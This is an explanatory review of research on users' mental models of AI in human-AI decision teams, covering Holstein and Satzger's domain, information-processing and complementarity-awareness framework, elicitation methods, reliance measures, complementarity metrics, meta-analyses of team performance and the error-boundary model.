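# What users understand about the task, the AI and their own strengths, and how it shapes human-AI teams

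## What must a person understand to work well with an AI?

Human-AI collaboration is work in which a person and an AI system both contribute to one result. Hospitals use it for diagnosis, banks for financial decisions and factories for spotting production faults. In most of the settings that researchers study, the AI makes a recommendation and a person decides whether to follow it. People and AI systems tend to fail on different cases, so a person who knows where each tends to fail could do better with the AI than either would alone. Researchers call this complementary team performance. It requires the person to tell good advice from bad in each case, which depends on what they understand about the task, the AI and their own abilities. Psychologists have long called this kind of understanding a mental model.

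A mental model is a simplified inner picture of something, which a person uses to explain it and predict what it will do. The idea goes back to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, whose book *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) starts from the power of thought to predict events. An engineer, for example, can know that a bridge will carry a train before the bridge is built. In Craik's account, a person translates an outside process into symbols, reasons from those symbols to others, and translates the result back into a claim about the world. He compared this to Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea but adds up oscillations so that the total closely follows the height of the water. He argued that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head can try out alternatives and react to situations before they arise. He also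 noted that any working model is an analogy, and because it differs from the thing it imitates, it must break down somewhere.

More than 25 years later the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird developed a separate theory under the same name. It began as an account of how people understand what they hear and read. According to *Reasoning about possibilities*, the theory's central assumption is that a mental model is iconic, meaning that its structure matches that of the situation as far as possible. If someone hears that the fork is left of the plate and the plate is left of the cup, they can read off from their mental model that the fork is left of the cup.

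Users rarely build their mental models with care. Gero, Ashktorab and colleagues (2021), in *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting*, contrast the mental models that users form quickly and without noticing with the conceptual models that experts build slowly and deliberately. They also cite Donald Norman's conclusion, from studying human error with machines, that mental models are incomplete and unstable, and that people care more about whether a model is useful than whether it is accurate.

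People's pictures of a system also differ in depth. *Tell Me More?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012) separates functional understanding, which is knowing how to use a system, from structural understanding, which is knowing how and why it works. Someone with only a functional model of a computer can write a letter on it but cannot repair it when it fails to start. Functional understanding is still useful. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a novice who believes that a computer remembers what they type once they press "save". This crude picture correctly predicts that switching off without saving will lose the work. The 2012 experiment applied the distinction to an AI music recommender. All 62 participants learned how to steer it towards music they liked, but only half also learned that it judged how similar two artists were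 by weighing the words people use to describe them.

### From human teams to a person and an AI

Psychologists had categorized what members of human teams need to understand long before anyone applied the idea to AI. In 1993 Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse proposed that good teams share four mental models: of their equipment, of the task, of how members interact, and of what each teammate knows and is good or bad at. *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance* (Mathieu, Heffner and colleagues, 2000) combined these into two, taskwork (equipment and task) and teamwork (interaction and teammates). In the study, 56 pairs of undergraduates flew simulated combat missions on a personal computer. Pairs with more similar models of either the task or the team coordinated better, and pairs that coordinated better tended to get better results.

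Lim and Klein (2006), in *Team mental models and team performance*, studied the division between taskwork and teamwork outside the laboratory, in 71 combat teams in the Singapore Army. Each team had seven or eight soldiers, who were ten weeks into their service. Every soldier rated how closely related 91 pairs of statements about taskwork were (one statement concerned the characteristics of the enemy's weapons), then did the same for 91 pairs about teamwork (one statement was "Team members trust each other"). A program turned each soldier's ratings into a network that placed closely related statements near each other. The researchers scored each network for similarity to those of the soldier's teammates and for accuracy against the averaged network of three experienced captains. Three weeks later, assessors scored the teams on six jungle exercises, such as laying an ambush and evacuating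 the injured.

All four scores correlated with performance. The accuracy of the taskwork models had the strongest correlation (0.42), followed by taskwork similarity (0.29), teamwork accuracy (0.23) and teamwork similarity (0.21). After adjustment for differences between the three battalions, the two taskwork scores together explained 19% of the variation in performance and the two teamwork scores 10%. These correlations don't establish that better understanding improved performance, since a team of quick learners might both understand soldiering better and do it better. But a meta-analysis by DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010) also found that both the content and the structure of team members' knowledge predict how well the team performs. The evidence on accuracy was less settled when Lim and Klein wrote. Of the earlier studies they cite, one found that accurate models help and two found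 no direct effect.

Studies of human-AI teams usually examine something much narrower than the work of an infantry section, the AI-advised decision, in which the AI recommends and a person decides. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) describes it formally, building on earlier work by Gagan Bansal and colleagues. The AI receives a case, such as a blurred photograph, computes a probability for every possible answer and recommends the most probable one. That probability serves as its confidence. The person then either accepts the recommendation or solves the case independently.

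If only getting the right answer matters, users should accept the AI's answer when the AI is more likely than they are to be right on that case, and otherwise solve the problem themselves. This requires knowing both the AI's chance of being right and their own, and users seldom know either. A confidence score helps them estimate the AI's chance if the AI is well calibrated, meaning that answers it gives with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. To estimate their own chance, users have to rely on self-knowledge. Users who get these judgments right show appropriate reliance, which means they follow the AI when it is right and keep their own answer when it is wrong. The common failure is overreliance, which is accepting advice when one's own judgment would have done better.

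### The three models

*Development of Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration* (Holstein and Satzger, 2025) describes what a person must understand to make good choices when working with an AI. They explain that older decision-support software followed explicit rules that encoded what people in the field already knew, so users who understood the field could also follow the software. Neural networks offer no such rules, so their users also need to understand how the system gets from inputs to recommendations and how its abilities fit together with their own. Holstein and Satzger also object that most research treats users as fixed, when their understanding changes as they work with a system.

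Holstein and Satzger extend Lim and Klein's two mental models, taskwork and teamwork, to three. Taskwork becomes the domain model, which is the user's understanding of the task and of what the data show about the world, including which information matters, how the variables are related, what is pattern and what is noise, and what causes what. They divide teamwork into two models. The information-processing model is the user's understanding of how the AI turns inputs into answers and when those answers are reliable, including which inputs weigh most and where the system has biases. The complementarity-awareness model is the user's understanding of their own biases and limits, and of when they are the better judge, when the AI is, and when neither is enough and they should look for help elsewhere. Holstein and Satzger match these three models, in order, to components of the collaboration: the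 data, the AI and the person.

For each model they propose one way to develop it, taken from an established theory, and they turn the pairing into a proposition.

| Mental model | Component | Proposed mechanism | Source theory | Proposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | Data | Data contextualization: showing users the patterns and background of the data | Endsley's situation awareness (1995): people notice the relevant facts, grasp what they mean together, and anticipate what comes next | Users who receive it while deciding understand the relevant context better, and the team ultimately performs better |
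| Information-processing | AI | Reasoning transparency: showing users how the AI reaches its answers | Lyons's transparency framework (2013): people who work with a robot need to see its decision principles and its limits | Users who receive it while deciding understand better how the AI turns inputs into recommendations, and the team ultimately performs better |
| Complementarity-awareness | Person | Performance feedback: showing users how well they and the AI have done | Flavell's metacognition (1979): people monitor and judge their own thinking | Users who receive it while deciding understand their own abilities relative to the AI's better, and the team ultimately performs better |

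Holstein and Satzger restrict the framework to systems that learn patterns from data to make predictions, and to cases where a person makes the final decision. They justify the focus on human authority partly by citing the European Union's AI Act, which requires human oversight.

One example illustrates all three models. An engineer is looking for anomalies in a manufacturing process when an AI system raises an alarm. She knows from her information-processing model that the system reacted to a sudden drop in temperature followed by a gradual rise. She recognizes from her domain model that the likely cause is someone opening the windows in winter, which doesn't affect product quality in this plant. Her complementarity-awareness model gives her the confidence to overrule the system, so she dismisses the alarm.

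If an engineer did not know what the system reacts to, she would not know which reading had set off an alarm. If she did not know the plant, she would see the temperature curve but could not tell whether it mattered. If she knew both but not how her own abilities compare with the system's, she might still defer to it, assuming it had picked up something she had missed.

The contribution of complementarity-awareness is the hardest to identify here. Once the engineer knows what triggered the alarm and what caused the curve, she can conclude almost directly that the alarm is false, and then she only has to be willing to act on that conclusion. That willingness looks more like confidence than knowledge. Complementarity-awareness would matter more in a case she could not check, where she might go with her own judgment only because she knows from experience that she usually beats the system on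 temperature alarms in winter. The example also assumes that the alarm is false. A heater that cuts out and restarts could leave much the same curve, and an engineer who was too sure that her windows explained it would mistakenly dismiss that alarm too.

### Three propositions without a test

Holstein and Satzger presented the framework at the International Conference on Information Systems in Nashville in December 2025. The work is conceptual. They derive their propositions by argument from existing theories, and they put empirical validation first on their research agenda. They write that researchers have studied explanations of AI systems extensively, while data contextualization as a way to build domain understanding remains largely unexplored and work on performance feedback has only recently begun. They also accept that each mechanism can do harm. Data displays can highlight misleading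 patterns, simplified explanations can misrepresent how the system works, and feedback from a small or unrepresentative set of cases can make users overconfident.

No direct test seems to have followed. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's page *Dr. Joshua Holstein* lists his publications into 2026, and none of the titles suggests one. If one exists, it is most likely in Holstein's 2026 dissertation, *Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration*. Its subtitle, *Contextualizing Data for Decision-Making*, emphasizes the first of the three mechanisms. The university library links the dissertation to the framework paper and five others, including studies of contextual information and misleading explanations. Both subjects bear on the propositions, but Holstein and Satzger had already drawn on that research when they built the framework, so it cannot serve as an independent test.

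The propositions would be hard to test in any case, because each combines the claim that a mechanism improves the user's understanding with the claim that better understanding improves the team's results. An experiment that measures only results cannot show that understanding affected them. The second claim is also less certain than it looks, since a person who correctly assesses their own ability and the AI's may still have a reason to follow whichever is the worse judge.

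The formal model in *When Thinking Pays Off* shows why. Let *a* be the AI's chance of being right on a case and *h* the person's. A right answer earns a reward *r*, a wrong one costs a penalty *b*, and solving the case oneself takes effort that costs *c*. Accepting the advice is then worth *a·r* − (1 − *a*)·*b* on average. Solving the case is worth *h·r* − (1 − *h*)·*b* − *c*. Accepting is at least as good whenever

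*a* ≥ *h* − *c* / (*r* + *b*).

Suppose that reward and penalty are both 1 and effort costs 0.2. The threshold drops by 10 percentage points, so someone who would be right 85% of the time does best to accept advice that is right only 76% of the time. This person overrelies on the AI despite having a perfect complementarity-awareness model. The drop in the threshold shrinks as the stakes rise, but it disappears only when effort costs nothing.

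To see whether pay could correct this, Holstein and colleagues gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs, showing them an AI's suggestion and its level of confidence. One group earned 6 pence for every correct answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus 3 more for any image they solved correctly without taking the AI's answer. A third earned 3 pence, plus 6 more for any image they solved correctly when the AI's confidence was low. People simply accepted the AI's answer on 50% of images in the first group, 13% in the second and 20% in the third.

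Accuracy barely changed, at 64.3% with flat pay, 63.2% with the bonus on every image and 65.3% with the targeted bonus. The researchers report these tiny differences as statistically significant, but with 60 people in a group the significance must come from the way the analysis weights participants. The targeted bonus did raise accuracy from 49.9% to 57.3% on the images where people tend to beat the AI, which is where it should help. In the group with a bonus on every image, some people chose to solve images on which they already agreed with the AI, purely to collect the money. The experiment did not measure anyone's mental models, so it does not show how much participants understood. It does show that reliance can change a great deal with no new information about the AI, the task or oneself, which makes it harder to infer understanding from behavior.

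### Where the division blurs

The framework draws on research on human teams, but part of that research does not apply to human-AI teams. Much of what Lim and Klein measured was the similarity of teammates' mental models. In the framework only the human has a mental model, so similarity has no obvious counterpart. Holstein and Satzger even warn against letting users' mental models align with the AI system over time, because a person who has come to see every case as the AI does can no longer catch its errors. Accuracy does carry over, though the studies of human teams disagreed about it. The AI could count as equipment in the four-part scheme of 1993, which would put knowledge of it under taskwork. Holstein and Satzger instead treat it as a teammate, which is why they split the teamwork model in two.

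Holstein and Satzger are also inconsistent about how separate the three models are. The introduction calls them "complementary and independent", but the abstract and the body of the paper call them "interdependent". The second description fits their argument better. They explain that domain knowledge shows people where their expertise ends, and that seeing which patterns the AI relies on can change how someone understands the domain. They probably mean that the models are defined separately but affect one another in practice. That is reasonable, but it makes the framework hard to test. If an explanation of the AI's reasoning may also improve the domain model, and feedback may improve all three, then almost any pattern of results is compatible with the framework. A sharper version would predict that each mechanism improves the model it targets more than it improves the other two. Holstein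 and Satzger leave direct effects across models to future research.

Knowledge of the AI's reliability is harder to classify because it falls under two models. The information-processing model includes the AI's strengths, limitations and biases, and when its outputs are reliable. The complementarity-awareness model includes one's own limits in relation to the AI's strengths and weaknesses. In the notation above, *a* belongs to the information-processing model, while *h* and the comparison between the two belong to complementarity-awareness. This division is workable, but it implies that a user cannot have a good complementarity-awareness model without much of the information-processing model. It also implies that performance feedback comparing the person's record with the AI's must teach the user something about both models.

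The mechanisms also overlap. Holstein and Satzger list feature importances, which are scores for how much each input matters, as one way to contextualize data. They list SHAP, a technique that produces such scores for an opaque model, as one way to make reasoning transparent. Measures of uncertainty appear under both headings, under data because they can reveal that an important variable is missing, and under reasoning because they can reveal gaps in what the AI learned from. A bar chart of input weights therefore gives a user two of the three mechanisms, and an experiment with that chart bears on two propositions at once.

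Gero, Ashktorab and colleagues (2020) studied how people understand an AI partner in Passcode, a word game in which one player gives one-word hints and the other guesses the target word. The AI that gave the hints, WordBot, was a neural network with access to a large database of general knowledge. When the researchers tried to set out what an accurate understanding of WordBot would include, they found that a description of its design was not enough. For example, the database covers Paris's museums and its status as the capital of France, but WordBot's hints for "paris" were "city", "usa" and "plant".

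The researchers analyzed how WordBot plays, observed 11 people who thought aloud as they played with it, and identified three components of a player's understanding of the system. Global behavior is how the system acts over a whole game or series of games. For example, WordBot does not use past rounds to adjust its hints. Knowledge distribution is which subjects the system handles well and which badly. About 11% of WordBot's hints on food and cooking were bad, compared with 35% on geography. Local behavior is what the system does in a single move, such as giving a synonym (29% of the time) or an antonym (11%).

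All three components describe the AI. In Holstein and Satzger's terms, they subdivide the information-processing model and leave out the other two. The game doesn't contradict their division, but it suggests that the information-processing model is too coarse. In their framework, "how the AI turns inputs into answers" and "when its answers are reliable" look like one body of knowledge. Yet someone could know the design and training of WordBot's network in detail and still be surprised by how little it could do with Paris.

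In the follow-up study, 89 people played five or ten rounds online as the guesser and then answered questions about WordBot. Those who won less often were more likely to believe that it remembered earlier games, which it did not, and that it adjusted its hints to their wrong guesses, which it rarely did. They also overestimated how often it gave antonyms. On the questions about subject knowledge, the differences between frequent and infrequent winners were too small to be statistically reliable. Familiarity with machine learning or coding did not predict winning. People who played ten rounds understood WordBot no better than those who played five, so exposure alone may not produce accurate mental models. It is unclear whether better mental models helped people win or whether winning players simply had a clearer view of how WordBot behaved.

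*Exploring Human-AI Collaboration Using Mental Models of Early Adopters* (2025), a study of people who work with several generative AI agents at once, uses a different set of dimensions: how to use the tool, when to use it, and what it can do. "When to use it" is close to complementarity-awareness, and "what it can do" is close to the reliability half of the information-processing model. "How to use it" is functional understanding, which Holstein and Satzger's framework omits. The omission matters little in AI-advised decisions, where the user only has to accept or reject an answer. But someone who works with a language model has to decide what to ask, how to phrase it and when to ask again, and skill at this may matter as much as anything in the other models.

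Saßmannshausen and Wagener (2026), in *Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI*, propose another three-part framework, also argued from theory. They hold that the mental models people bring from deterministic technology and human teamwork systematically misdescribe generative AI, which can be superhuman on one task and brittle on the next. If they are right, a user who thinks of the AI as a teammate will expect the wrong things of it. For example, a human colleague who handles hard problems well can usually handle easy ones too, but the same can't be assumed of generative AI.

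## How are a user's understanding and a team's performance measured?

Testing Holstein and Satzger's propositions requires measuring both what users understand and how well the team performs. Both are hard to measure, because researchers can't observe a mental model directly and a team's score means little until they decide what to compare it with.

### Drawing out a mental model

Elicitation means getting a person's mental model into a form that others can examine. The workshop proposal *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2027) sorts elicitation methods into four types. The researcher leads in the first type, interviews and open-text questions, while the user leads in the second, thinking aloud and teach-back. Thinking aloud means talking while using the system, and teach-back means explaining it as if to a learner. The third type, structured judgments,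 includes comprehension scales and prediction tests, which ask users what the AI will do in a given case. The fourth, artifact-based methods, has users draw the system or sort cards into groups. Many studies skip elicitation and infer understanding from behavior, such as how often users accept advice.

Interviews can reveal beliefs that researchers would not have thought to ask about. But they capture only what people can put into words, and a question like "How does it decide?" may prompt someone to invent a theory on the spot. Drawings help people express ideas that are hard to put into words, but a sketch of boxes and arrows shows what the user thinks is inside the system and rarely shows how often they expect it to fail.

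Quizzes give scores that researchers can compare across people. But they need an answer key, so someone must first work out how the AI behaves, as Gero and colleagues did by analyzing WordBot's games. Quizzes also miss false beliefs that the researcher did not anticipate. Sanchez and colleagues give the example of a programmer who believes that a coding agent cannot read files listed in .gitignore, which tells version-control software what to leave out. That programmer might unknowingly send sensitive data to another company, and a general quiz on how language models work would not reveal the mistake. Users can instead rate their own understanding, which requires no answer key, but these ratings measure how well people think they understand.

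Prediction tests come closest to Craik's idea of a mental model as something that lets a person anticipate events, but a user can do well on them by knowing the task and nothing about the AI. If the AI is right on 90% of cases, someone who always knows the right answer and assumes the AI does too will predict its answer 90% of the time. The AI's mistakes are more informative about the user's understanding of the AI, so a good test includes many of them or scores them separately.

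Behavior is the easiest thing to record, but it is also the hardest to interpret. The pay experiment by Holstein and colleagues showed that people may start accepting advice much less often without having learned anything new about the AI.

Researchers disagree about how much it matters which method they use to elicit users' mental models. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) finds enough evidence to conclude that different methods can converge on the same mental model. Sanchez and colleagues worry that each method rests on its own assumptions about what a mental model is, which makes results hard to compare. Both could be right, because methods may agree when researchers apply them to the same people and the same system, but published studies usually differ in method, people and system.

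The most thorough study of this practice, *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy, 2026), is a systematic review of 88 empirical studies that elicited people's mental models of AI systems. For each study, it records how the researchers defined a mental model, how they elicited it, what type of mental model their method assumed and what type of AI was involved.

The review reports three findings. First, some studies evaluate how well users understand a particular system, while others examine people's lay theories about a whole class of systems. Second, researchers look for more than functional and structural mental models. Some look for analogies, and others for human traits that users attribute to the AI. Third, the type of system and the habits of a research community shape the choice of method more than any theory of mental models does, especially in research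 on predictive and explainable AI and on self-driving or driver-assist vehicles. The review ends with nine guidelines to help researchers choose their methods more deliberately.

All 88 studies are about people's picture of the AI, so the review mainly covers what Holstein and Satzger call the information-processing model. The other two models need different instruments. For the domain model, the method Lim and Klein used on infantry teams would work. Users rate how closely pairs of statements about the task are related, and researchers compare the pattern of ratings with that of experts. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) has a simple measure for part of the complementarity-awareness model. It asked participants how many questions they had answered correctly and subtracted the true number, so someone who claims 12 and got 9 scores +3, which is overconfidence. The score shows whether people misjudge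 their overall record, but not whether they know which answers were wrong.

The timing of measurement also matters. Steyvers and Kumar's *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* distinguishes the mental models people hold before using an AI, which rest mostly on prior beliefs, from those they hold after using it. The difference can be large. Cena and Grasso's (2025) systematic review, *Exploring users' mental models of conversational agents*, attributes much of the frustration with chatbots and voice assistants to a gap between what users expect and what they get.

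### Estimating what people think an AI can do

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) measures such expectations and tracks how they change. It uses item response theory, which test designers use to separate a test-taker's ability from the difficulty of the questions. In its simplest form, the expected score of person *i* on problem set *j* depends on the difference *a<sub>i</sub>* − *d<sub>j</sub>*, where *a* is ability and *d* is difficulty. A statistical procedure can estimate both from many people's scores on many problem sets. Kelly and colleagues applied the same equation to people's guesses about scores, to estimate how able a participant believes the AI to be and how hard they believe each problem set is for it.

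In a January 2023 study, 203 online workers answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and math. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of a partner, either another person or an AI. The researchers chose language models whose accuracy on each topic was close to that of the human partners, so any difference in the estimates had to come from whether the partner was labeled a person or an AI. Two-thirds of participants then saw both true scores after every set, and the rest saw neither.

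Participants who got no feedback expected a human partner to beat them by 0.8 points out of 12 and an AI to beat them by 3.0. Feedback shrank this gap, mostly within the first four to six sets, but did not close it. By the end, participants still rated a strong AI about 0.6 points above an equally strong human, and a weak AI about 0.2 points above an equally weak human. Participants also misjudged themselves, predicting similar scores for themselves and the weak partners, who scored about 3 points lower than the average participant.

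The equation also let the researchers test how detailed these beliefs were. They compared a version in which people credit the AI with one general ability to a version with a separate ability for each of the four topics, and tested both on held-out estimates. A blind guess among the 13 possible scores gives each a chance of about 8%. The single-ability version gave participants' actual estimates a typical probability of about 16%, and the four-topic version about 18%. So people did form some picture of the AI's strengths and weaknesses, though the gain is modest. They also wrongly expected the AI's abilities to rise and fall together across topics much more than a person's. The true pattern was nearly the same for both. Kelly and colleagues call this a "general intelligence" bias, and it makes people underrate an AI where it is strongest and overrate it where it is weakest.

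A similar comparison of models showed how people use their own ability to judge a partner's. The model that best fitted participants' estimates of a human partner started from their view of their own ability and added a difference. For estimates of the AI, a model that ignored participants' view of themselves fitted slightly better. This matters for complementarity-awareness, which depends on comparing one's own ability with the AI's.

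The approach is limited because someone can correctly predict that an AI will get 8 of 12 math questions right without knowing which 8, and a person deciding whether to take its advice needs to know which. The experiment also covered only trivia and language models that performed about as well as ordinary people. Expecting an AI to do far better at trivia was a mistake with those models but would often be correct today. Researchers have since used related methods to estimate a person's skill at working with an AI separately from their skill at working alone.

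### Better than whom?

A team that includes an AI can beat the person working alone and still be a waste of that person's time. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) separates human augmentation, in which a person does better with the AI than without it, from synergy, which is another name for complementary team performance. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines it in terms of loss, a number that measures error on a set of cases. If *L<sub>H</sub>*, *L<sub>AI</sub>* and *L<sub>HAI</sub>* are the losses of the person, the AI and the team, the team achieves complementarity when

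*L<sub>HAI</sub>* < min(*L<sub>H</sub>*, *L<sub>AI</sub>*).

The stricter standard spread because augmentation was too easy to show. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal and colleagues pointed out that many earlier studies credited explanations with improving team performance, but in all of them the AI was much more accurate than both the person and the team. When the AI is that much more accurate, anything that makes people agree with it more often, including blind trust, will raise the team's score.

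A team either meets the definition or doesn't, so the definition doesn't measure how close a team came. Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, therefore distinguish the improvement a team could achieve from the improvement it does achieve. *Addressing the Synergy Gap* (2026) uses the term "synergy gap" for the persistent shortfall between the two.

Suppose a person and an AI each work through the same 100 cases. Both get the same 60 right, only the AI gets another 20, only the person gets another 10, and neither gets the last 10. The AI scores 80 and the person scores 70. The person then sees the AI's recommendations and can change their answers. If they keep every answer that both got right and never solve a case that both got wrong, the team's score depends entirely on the 30 cases that only one of them got right.

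| Who is right working alone | Cases | Right if the user follows the AI in 14 of 20 and resists it in 4 of 10 | Right if the user follows the AI in 16 of 20 and resists it in 8 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Only the AI | 20 | 14 | 16 |
| Only the person | 10 | 4 | 8 |
| Neither | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 78 | 84 |

The team with 78 right beats the person by eight cases and loses to the AI by two. The team with 84 right beats both. For a team to beat the AI, the number of AI mistakes the user catches has to exceed the number of correct recommendations they reject. The user in the first team caught 4 mistakes and rejected 6 correct recommendations, and the user in the second caught 8 and rejected 4. Only ten of the AI's mistakes can be caught, so a team cannot beat the AI if its user rejects ten or more correct recommendations.

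A team that always chose the correct answer when either partner had proposed it would get 90 cases right, ten more than the AI alone. The better team gained four. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* points out that partners who exchange information may settle on an answer that neither proposed at first, so a team could even exceed 90.

The size of the two middle rows depends on why the partners differ. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) cites two sources of complementarity identified by Hemmer and colleagues. One is information asymmetry, as when a doctor has examined the patient and the AI has seen only the scan. The other is capability asymmetry, as when both see the same picture but are good at recognizing different things. If neither is present, understanding cannot help much. In the experiment reported in *Who Should I Trust*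 (2023), teams beat both the person and the AI by only about 3–4%. The paper attributes the small gain partly to the low number of cases that only one partner could handle.

### Two ratios for reliance

Accuracy alone does not show how a team reached its score, so many studies also report how often the user's final answer matches the AI's. But *Explain To Decide* (2023) notes that the two may match only because the user independently reached the same answer. In the example above, a person who ignored the AI completely would still match it on at least 60 cases.

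Schemmer and colleagues proposed a measure that avoids this. The user answers each case, sees the AI's advice, and answers again. Relative AI reliance is how often the user switches to the right answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often the user keeps their answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong. For the team with 78 right, relative AI reliance is 14/20, or 0.7, and relative self-reliance is 4/10, or 0.4. For the team with 84, both ratios are 0.8.

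Reporting the two separately shows effects that a single score would hide. According to *Explain To Decide*, explanations in Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment affected relative AI reliance but had no significant effect on relative self-reliance. The explanations changed how people followed good advice, but there was no sign that they helped people resist bad advice.

Researchers use different terms for the same reliance behavior. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compares three schemes for classifying it. When a user starts with a wrong answer and adopts the AI's right one, this counts as appropriate reliance in the traditional scheme, correct AI reliance in Schemmer and colleagues' scheme, and beneficial over-reliance in a third scheme, which is based on the idea that technology dominates its users. A reader comparing two studies of "overreliance"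 has to check which scheme each uses.

The ratios are also based on how decisions turned out. Following advice that is right 95% of the time is sensible, but when the advice is wrong and the user's first answer was right, relative self-reliance counts following it as a failure. In the 100 cases above, the AI is right in 20 of the 30 cases that only one partner gets right. A user who knows this but can't tell the 20 from the other 10 should follow the AI every time. Their relative self-reliance would be zero, but they would score 80, compared with 78 for the user who tried to be selective. To score above 80, a user needs some ability to tell these cases apart, whether from knowing the task, the AI or their own blind spots. Low self-reliance can therefore mean that the user understands too little, or that the cases gave no sign of when the AI was wrong.

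### What pooled experiments show

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. It expressed every comparison as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. On average, human-AI teams did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23). According to the summary in *Confirmation bias* (2025), teams lost on decision tasks and gained on content creation. Teams beat both people and AI alone when the people were better than the AI to begin with, but usually did worse than the AI when the AI was better.

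Those experiments mostly involved older, non-generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers, screen them and extract the data. The agents went through 15,495 records and kept 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Again, people with an AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35.

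The second figure rests on much less evidence, because only 54 of the experiments measured the AI alone, while 451 compared people with and without it. Dropping eight outlying experiments shrinks the shortfall from 0.35 to 0.20. The benchmark probably exaggerates the shortfall a little, because the partner that scored higher in an experiment sometimes did so by chance. Results also varied widely between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular team. Still, two largely separate bodies of evidence agree, and it is fair to conclude that most teams studied so far would have scored higher by leaving the task to the better partner.

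Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from the AI when it was stronger than they were. This is consistent with the 2024 results because the two comparisons have different baselines. A weaker person does much better with a strong AI than alone, even if they spoil some of its answers, but those spoiled answers make the team worse than the AI alone. Teams also came closer to synergy, or exceeded it, when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work. The researchers treat this as a lead for future experiments, since studies that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways.

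None of this shows whether the teams fell short because their members lacked understanding. The most relevant evidence is in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025), which checked whether participants in the 74 papers from the 2024 meta-analysis had any chance to learn, and found that mostly they did not. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no outcome feedback, so participants were never told the correct answers. Only 10 of the 74 papers gave outcome feedback in any condition.

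Teams tended to do worse than the better partner in studies without feedback (*g* = −0.17) and better in studies with it (*g* = 0.12), though neither effect is clearly different from zero. The contrast was sharper when people saw explanations of the AI's reasoning. Teams given explanations but no feedback did clearly worse than the better partner (*g* = −0.31). Teams given both tended to do better (*g* = 0.30), although the range of plausible values includes a loss. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can find out whether the AI was right.

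In Holstein and Satzger's terms, this would mean that reasoning transparency works only together with performance feedback, whereas their propositions treat each mechanism separately. The evidence is thin, however. Only 24 of the 370 comparisons combined explanations with feedback. No study in the set randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies that provided it may have differed from the others in ways that matter more. Most also reported only average scores over the whole session, which don't show whether performance improved from early to late cases.

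### What accuracy leaves out

These meta-analyses compare more than accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues also include completion times, reversing the sign so that faster counts as better. They warn that putting speed, accuracy and creative quality on one scale does not make them equivalent for practical decisions. A hospital may accept slower diagnoses to reduce errors, while a company sorting customer emails may accept more errors to save time.

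Counting the user's effort can change which team is judged better. Under the model from *When Thinking Pays Off*, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, a penalty of 1 for a wrong one and a deduction of 0.2 for solving a case oneself, accepting all the AI's answers gives 80 right and 20 wrong, for a score of 60. The team with 84 right scores 68 before effort, but its user worked out every case before seeing the advice, which deducts 20 and leaves 48. This team achieved complementary team performance by the usual definition, yet its user would have been better off accepting all the AI's answers. The collaboration scores higher only if the deduction for effort is less than 0.08 per case. With a penalty of 10 for a wrong answer, that limit rises to 0.44.

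Single-session experiments also don't show how working with an AI changes the person over time. Vaccaro and colleagues note that their estimates do not establish how it affects learning or the retention of skills, which researchers can find out only by testing people after the AI is taken away. A loss of skills could eventually lower the team's accuracy too. If the user in the example could no longer solve five of the ten cases that only they got right, the best result from choosing between the two answers would fall from 90 to 85, even though the AI had not changed.

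## Can a less accurate AI make a better team if its errors are easier to predict?

Two AI systems that make the same number of mistakes can be very different to work with. If one fails only on a kind of case that its user can recognize, the user can handle those cases and accept its answers on the rest. If the other's mistakes look just like its successes, the user must either check every answer or put up with the errors. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) formally described this difference and tested it with a game.

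### The error boundary

Bansal and colleagues describe AI-advised decisions as a cycle of four steps. The environment presents a case, *x*, the AI recommends an action, *h*(*x*), the person accepts or overrides it, and the environment returns a reward. The reward depends on the decision, on the best possible decision (which the person can't see in advance) and on how much time or other resources the decision took. The team's performance is the sum of these rewards over many cycles. People also learn from each reward whether trusting the AI on that case was the right choice.

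The error boundary is a function, *f*, that returns "true" for every case the AI gets right and "false" for every case it gets wrong. It differs from the decision boundary, which separates cases by the answer the AI gives. For example, a spam filter's decision boundary separates the emails it blocks from those it lets through, while its error boundary separates the emails it sorts correctly from those it doesn't.

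The user's mental model of the error boundary is another function, *m*. It takes what the user can see of a case and returns "trust" or "don't trust". It covers only the reliability half of Holstein and Satzger's information-processing model, so a user can have an accurate *m* without knowing how the AI works. Where *m* and *f* differ, the user either accepts a wrong answer or rejects a right one. The two functions may also use different information. For example, a doctor may know things about a patient that the records omit.

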